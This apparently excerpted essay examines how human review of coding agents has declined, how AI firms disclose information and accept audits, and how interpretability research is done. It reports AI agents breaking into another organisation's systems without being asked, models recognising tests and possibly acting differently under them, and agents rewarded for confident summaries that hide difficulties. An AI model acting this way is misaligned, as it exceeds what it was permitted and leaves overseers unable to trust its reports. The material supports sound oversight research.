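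The interruption rate is also measured per turn rather than per action. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a novice at the task set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, the new users' rate of 5% of turns means one interruption per 100 actions, and the experienced users' 9% means one per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt less often per action.

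By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users can also easily reject plans for harmless reasons, such as preferring another approach. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a dangerous command.

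### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which uses a separate model to approve or reject each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

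Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check the default a week later for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. It also had a commercial interest, since it reported that business customers who used the check shipped about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Each faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got past 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

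Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is weak because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm, but these people, unlike the testers, were doing their own work. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

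Testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which suggests that a person would add little as a second line of defence. If human and machine errors were unrelated, testers would have rejected about 16. The commands the check missed seem to be hard for people to recognise too.

### Earlier research on reliable machines

People monitor an automated system less once they have found it reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms and cockpits. As designers automate more of a job, they leave the operator to watch for rare failures. She cited evidence that even motivated people cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. Operators also lose practice in the skills they need to take over.

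In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency in 40 people using a simple flight simulation. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant system noticed about a third of its misses, while those with the variable system noticed about four-fifths. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor, they caught nearly everything. Complacency therefore depended on competing work as well as trust, and programmers are usually thinking about something else when a permission prompt appears.

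Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper on recruiters bears more directly on whether success lowers scrutiny, because he assigned the quality of the AI at random. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each, with advice from a better AI, a worse one or none. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically, and this reduced effort hurt their accuracy more than the better advice helped it.

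### Plenty of checking, little of it useful

The testers only had to read a command and recognize that it was dangerous. Faults in finished code can be much harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the provided tests on two, and passed those tests but contained a silent defect on the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

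Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise it.

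In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would never have revealed this, so a user had to read the code closely or think to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users develop an instinct for when to step in.

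A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, one success was enough to restore misplaced trust, much as a good flight after a bad one reassured shuttle engineers. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw how their first three solutions performed, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of that.

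### Lost vigilance or better aim

A more favourable reading is that people are moving their attention to where it does most good. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. That fits their readiness to reject plans. Checking less is also sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions in a separate sample to be irreversible.

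Professional reviewers describe a similar shift. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees said AI had freed them to do this by clearing up minor problems first.

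But in the same survey, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it had become less common. People who were only redirecting their attention would have less reason to regret reviewing less thoroughly. More than half also found reviewing more draining than before. One interviewee complained that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

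Another interviewee, a developer, said reviewers used to check less when the author had a history of writing code that worked. That history is losing its value as evidence because reviewers can't tell how closely the author has looked at what an AI wrote. The developer said every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's. This is a good reason to check more carefully, but the same reviewers also have more code to read than before.

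Both readings are probably right about different risks. Attention to plans protects a project from solving the wrong problem, but it would not have caught the missing refunds, because the task's requirements were correct and the mistake was in the code. It also doesn't explain the paid testers' results, since a reviewer who chooses well what to check should be looking at clearly dangerous commands.

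### Twice the output, with no more reversals

If the abandoned checks had been catching many serious faults, dropping them should cause visible damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such damage at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the code joins the shared project. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

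Pull requests per active developer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

These percentages don't show that the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number on which a person wrote a comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Success brought more human scrutiny in total, but that scrutiny grew more slowly than the number of pull requests.

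The flat rate of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It suggests that much of the lost review was not preventing obvious breakage, or that the automated reviewers caught the same problems people would have. It is weaker evidence about latent flaws, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. The Therac-20's record looked clean for a similar reason. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals do not capture many defects, security incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

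### Whether supervising wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and code faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts, such as treating code that passes its tests as correct. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them worse at judging it.

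Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured in coding agents. If developers treat approvals as signs of success when they train or evaluate an agent, they will reward whatever tired users find easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is fair, but rapid improvement may also mean that agents need less correction. Much of their evidence for lasting harm to users' abilities comes from self-reports and from tasks such as essay writing, so it is weaker than the evidence that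 people miss things as they work.

Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the user catches them. A missed planted error is much clearer evidence of carelessness than a falling rejection rate, which could also mean that the agent is getting better. They caution that employers could misuse such tests to rate their staff.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing understanding directly at companies that build frontier models. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that reviewers' comments per line of code in prominent open-source AI projects had fallen by about half since early 2024. The fall was nearly as large for changes with no detectable AI involvement, so AI authorship alone doesn't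 explain it.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people could not use AI to answer. At least one of them would have to explain each important aspect of the design and the code, though nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

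The auditors could check a random sample of projects. If a share *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only one in 20 would.

Nobody has yet piloted these audits. They could reveal that a team has stopped understanding its own work, which a count of approvals cannot. But a team can understand its code and still overlook a fault, as Boeing's engineers did with MCAS. The audits would also need experts with deep access to a company's research, and few such experts are independent of the companies.

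### A second model as the checker

AI models are taking over much of the checking that people have dropped. The company that He and colleagues studied relied on them to review code, and Claude Code now relies on one to approve actions. The Claude Code model caught more than six times as many plainly destructive commands as the testers did, so for those commands it restored scrutiny that had been mostly nominal.

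Automated review may not relieve the people who still have to read code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents who had used AI for review said it improved the quality of their reviews, but they had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who hadn't used it. Developers with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

The checker can become another black box to users, who have little reason to ask which commands it allows once they no longer receive prompts. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms that monitor automatic equipment, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not monitor it well after a long period without trouble. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have approved nothing for hours, and the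 agent is doing something unusual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second check protects best when it fails for different reasons from the first, as with the Therac-20's independent circuits. An AI reviewer trained on data similar to the agent's may miss the same errors, and asking the agent to check its own work provides even less independence.

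Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless it is proven adequate. This claim is too strong for dangerous commands, where people performed so badly and where anyone can test the checker on examples with known answers. It is more persuasive for code review, because whether a program does the right thing often depends on what somebody wanted from it. If nobody has told the checker about refunds, for example, it has no way to determine that they matter.

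Planted errors could keep either kind of checker under scrutiny if someone other than its maker chose some of the errors and published how many the checker missed. Anthropic currently sells the agent, builds the checker and publishes the comparison that favours it.

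## Frontier AI companies: disclosure and outside audits as revenue grew

Outsiders cannot check most of what frontier developers claim about their models, including Anthropic's comparison of human and automated reviewers, unless the company publishes its data or gives them access. By the best available measure, AI companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, while the leading ones grew extremely fast. Yet by late 2026, three US states had passed laws aimed at the largest developers, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators work in its offices.

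### One hundred points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies tell the public about their main AI model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies. Each of its 100 indicators is a question worth one point. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company handles harm. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so one that pays its data workers badly can still earn the point for disclosing what it pays.

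Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into replying.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers revised the other 36. Some became stricter, such as the one that had given a company a point for any clear description of its model's abilities and now required it to list those it had specifically trained for. Others became more lenient. For example, a company without a figure for its energy use could now earn the point by naming the supplier that had it.

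The index also changed which companies it scored. The table shows the nine it scored in both 2024 and 2025, six of which it had also scored in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
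| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

The average for these nine fell from 55 to 49, a drop of six points instead of 17. About half of the headline fall came from four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43, so they still scored higher than in 2023. But much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed new information. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the drop in their scores.

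Some evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay. AI21 Labs disclosed computing power and energy use for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 model. So the decline was probably real but smaller than the averages suggest.

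No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest scores are for models that companies were offering in May 2025, before any of the state laws took effect.

### Why firms that sell to businesses disclose more

Four of the 13 companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) sell mainly to other businesses. They averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. The gap was widest for training data and computing power.

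The index doesn't establish why. Few consumers ask where a model's data came from, but corporate customers may ask before they build products on it, because they could be sued. IBM and Writer may also have had less to lose from disclosure. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, far less than frontier developers spend, so a rival would gain little by copying their methods. But selling to businesses cannot be the whole explanation, since Amazon scored only 39. One company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to enterprises.

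### Growth and the other reasons for secrecy

The fastest-growing companies did not lose the most points, although they should have if commercial success made companies secretive. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, and its score fell by five points. The largest falls were at Meta, which gave its model away, and at Mistral, a much smaller company. Mistral's case does suggest a commercial motive, though, because the index assessed it in 2024 on a model that anyone could download, and in 2025 on one that it kept on its own servers and sold access to.

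Thirteen companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and no edition of the index covers the later period when most of the revenue growth occurred. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for that quarter as $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

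Wan and colleagues discuss several other motives companies may have for hiding information. Copyright suits give them a reason to hide training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Competition gives them a reason to hide how much computing power they used and how they designed their models. Fear of liability discourages them from publishing tests of their models' risks. Security is a reason to hide how they protect their models from theft.

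The results best fit copyright and competition as reasons for withholding information. On average, companies earned only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power, but 69% for how they release models. The developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Liability may also matter, since only four companies published risk tests when they released a model, while 12 published tests of its abilities. Security explains less, because eight companies described their protections against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

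None of these motives explains why IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to choices by individual companies. That seems right, but success can make some of these motives stronger. A richer company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit, and its methods are worth more to rivals. The Post Office similarly stopped examining Horizon partly because it had convictions to protect. Staff at AI companies still work on the data and designs every day, so the companies have not forgotten what is inside their models in Latour's sense. But outsiders mostly receive test scores. Only two companies published the code and prompts others would need to repeat their tests of ability, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

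### Laws that apply above $500 million

State legislators have made some scrutiny depend on commercial success. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

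New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it, though a public finding that it had broken the law might matter more.

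Under both laws, the public learns mainly what the company writes about itself. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require them, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

A revenue threshold is easy to measure and spares start-ups the cost of compliance, so its use doesn't show that legislators were worried about revenue itself. Revenue is only a rough guide to danger, because a small company could build a model as capable as a large one's and avoid most of the duties. The California and New York laws also do little about training data and computing power, the subjects on which companies had disclosed least.

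### September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into another organisation's systems without being asked to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Several colleagues who still worked there supported him.

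Three days after news of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they behaved like those in the July incident. He noted that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

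His first proposal was that every frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members.

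OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also designing a body to regulate their own industry. On 15 September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the plan. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a report that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce its rules.

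The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The AI companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight too, until a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Their plan went ahead without federal oversight, which is FINRA's main safeguard against leniency.

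On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

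### Evaluators who share an office

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of what auditing requires "extremely naive". Chiodo said that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need to talk to people. But he also warned that evaluators who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks will make friends there and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

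These two concerns conflict, because the conversations that inform an auditor are also how friendships form. Banking, which Amodei cited as a precedent, has had this problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they worked alongside. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Boeing's case was worse in one respect, because the engineers who acted for the FAA were Boeing employees.

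Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet one of the evaluators it named is the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. That business gives Accenture a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, whatever the terms of the evaluation.

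Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. By that standard, six people cannot cover a company that has hired thousands. The six auditors also have to allow for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### The first redacted report

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but said the company could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already "lost the game" on safety. Edwards expected redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons rather than technical need.

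In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR said it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, as Amodei had promised. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

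Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly safety, since helping rivals speed up would undermine Amodei's call to slow down. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and readers can't tell which motive led to any particular one. The redactions matter because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers received METR's judgement without most of the material they would need to question it, much like the managers in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

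### Evidence to audit

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the July incident, had warned in September that talk of auditing was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI were too vague to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

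Cotra wanted outside investigators to produce evidence before anyone tried to certify it. They would form hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for ways to test them inside the company, and publish as much as possible of what they found. Other developers could then try the same methods on their own models, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the investigators' work, which would make it harder for a company to hire investigators who would go easy on it.

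Her argument is persuasive for broad claims, such as that a model is safe to release, but it applies less to narrow ones. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish whether a company ran a test it had promised or reported an incident on time. OpenAI had an internal record of the incident it kept quiet about, and an auditor who could read the right logs and question staff might have found it. Similarly, the claimants in the Horizon case made progress once they obtained Fujitsu's Known Error Log, without needing a theory of software reliability.

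Cotra acknowledged that investigators would have to accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. METR had not published its prompts or code for the July investigation, but she thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could, which was not true of METR's November report on Anthropic.

### Success, incidents or politics

The dates make it unlikely that the July incident created the demand for audits. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for the incident to have prompted the bill. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 for stronger rules because models were improving so quickly. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it received employee-like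 access.

The main cause seems to have been the models' growing capability, which is a technical kind of success. Revenue mattered more in deciding which companies the laws covered, and it gave critics a reason to distrust the companies' own proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A company in that position may sincerely want outside evaluators and also benefit when their presence reassures investors.

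The incidents probably affected the timing and depth of outside scrutiny. Within about three months of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic moved from having METR review its reports to letting METR's staff into its offices, and Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons. The resignation and the public alarm that followed may have hurried him. The standards body is harder to tie to any one event. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing it before Amodei's essay, but they may have started because of the July incident.

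Politics mostly determined who would be in charge. Without the federal order the companies had wanted, the accord was voluntary and the planned standards body answered to no government. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI could improve itself. If legislators adopted these proposals, a company could no longer end its evaluators' access when their findings became inconvenient.

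### What a weak audit is worth

An audit without access or standards may offer little beyond reassurance. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden fault, and an auditor who sees only selected documents passes every sound company and 90% of the faulty ones. A company that passes still has an 18% chance of a serious fault, compared with 20% before the audit. If better access let the auditor catch 70% of the faulty companies, that chance would fall to 7%. The public would see the same certificate in both cases, and customers and officials might take either as a reason to stop asking questions.

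Standards matter even when the auditor has good access. If a faulty company has a 30% chance of passing with any one auditor and can approach five who judge independently, the chance that at least one will pass it is 83%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would bar financial ties between developers and their evaluators, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

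Access is useful even without agreed standards, because people inside a company can find undisclosed incidents and broken promises. An auditor who had standards but no access could confirm little beyond the paperwork. METR's November report shows that even good access can leave the public with a conclusion it can't check, though the report did reveal how much was missing. The planned standards body could make audits more consistent, but if it certifies auditors as proposed, the audited companies will help decide who is qualified to audit them.

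## Interpretability research: what strong models did to the demand for it

The evaluators at Anthropic can read its logs and question its staff, but the staff cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from a model's internals. Demand for this research seems to have risen as models improved, though it should have fallen if success makes people stop asking how a technology works. However, by the end of 2026, teams at two leading companies had stopped treating a full explanation of a model as their main goal.

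### From numbers to words

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. A single number rarely stands for a single idea. Amodei explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that a model fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it had probably missed most of them. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps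 to produce "Austin". Researchers can test whether a feature influences the answers by turning it up or down. After Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Sparse autoencoders produce output that only specialists can read, while Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly. It does not directly reward truth or readability, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that the descriptions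 became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. They showed such signs on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Developers could not have learned this from the model's answers alone, and it gave them a reason to trust clean test results less.

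The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes they include details that aren't in the text. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't falsely report tests everywhere. But ordinary chats differ from coding problems in other ways, so a comparison with real coding sessions would be more convincing. Claude may also have recognised SWE-bench problems because they were in its training data, as OpenAI found with its own and other companies' models.

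The method also helped with ordinary faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

### A race, and a small field

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that the success of AI made interpretability research urgent. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He compared relying on a model's behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, because a deceptive model would behave well.

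Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, but Anthropic set a goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also argued that interpretability had commercial value, because some businesses, such as mortgage lenders, cannot legally use a system whose decisions they can't explain. A company that could explain its models would have customers its rivals could not serve.

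Investors also saw a market for interpretability tools. Goodfire, which sells them, raised $50 million in the month of Amodei's essay, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026. The $200 million total is only slightly more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

The field is also small by number of papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) called mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms, a small field that was growing quite quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 100 papers on it at three leading conferences in 2025. The three smallest of the five conferences in the study published 9,967 papers in total that year, so mechanistic interpretability made up at most about 1% of the papers at the three where it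 was counted. Keyword counts miss relevant papers with other labels, and one year's figure doesn't show whether the share was rising. Still, the same study found 3,720 papers with "language model" among their keywords across all five conferences.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Interpretability research could therefore attract more money and people every year and still fall further behind.

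### A method that lost to a simpler one

The first large retreat was from sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether the method was useful for the practical task of detecting harmful requests from users. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The researchers compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected the features to do better on the new prompts, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

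The probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data, and one that used about 20 could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such faults too. Smith and colleagues' team stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool.

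Researchers had judged sparse autoencoders largely by how accurately they could reproduce a model's activations from a small number of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A design could therefore score fairly well while missing most of the true features. Researchers had accepted good scores without knowing what produced them, much as benchmark users had done with the models themselves.

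### Unnecessary or too hard

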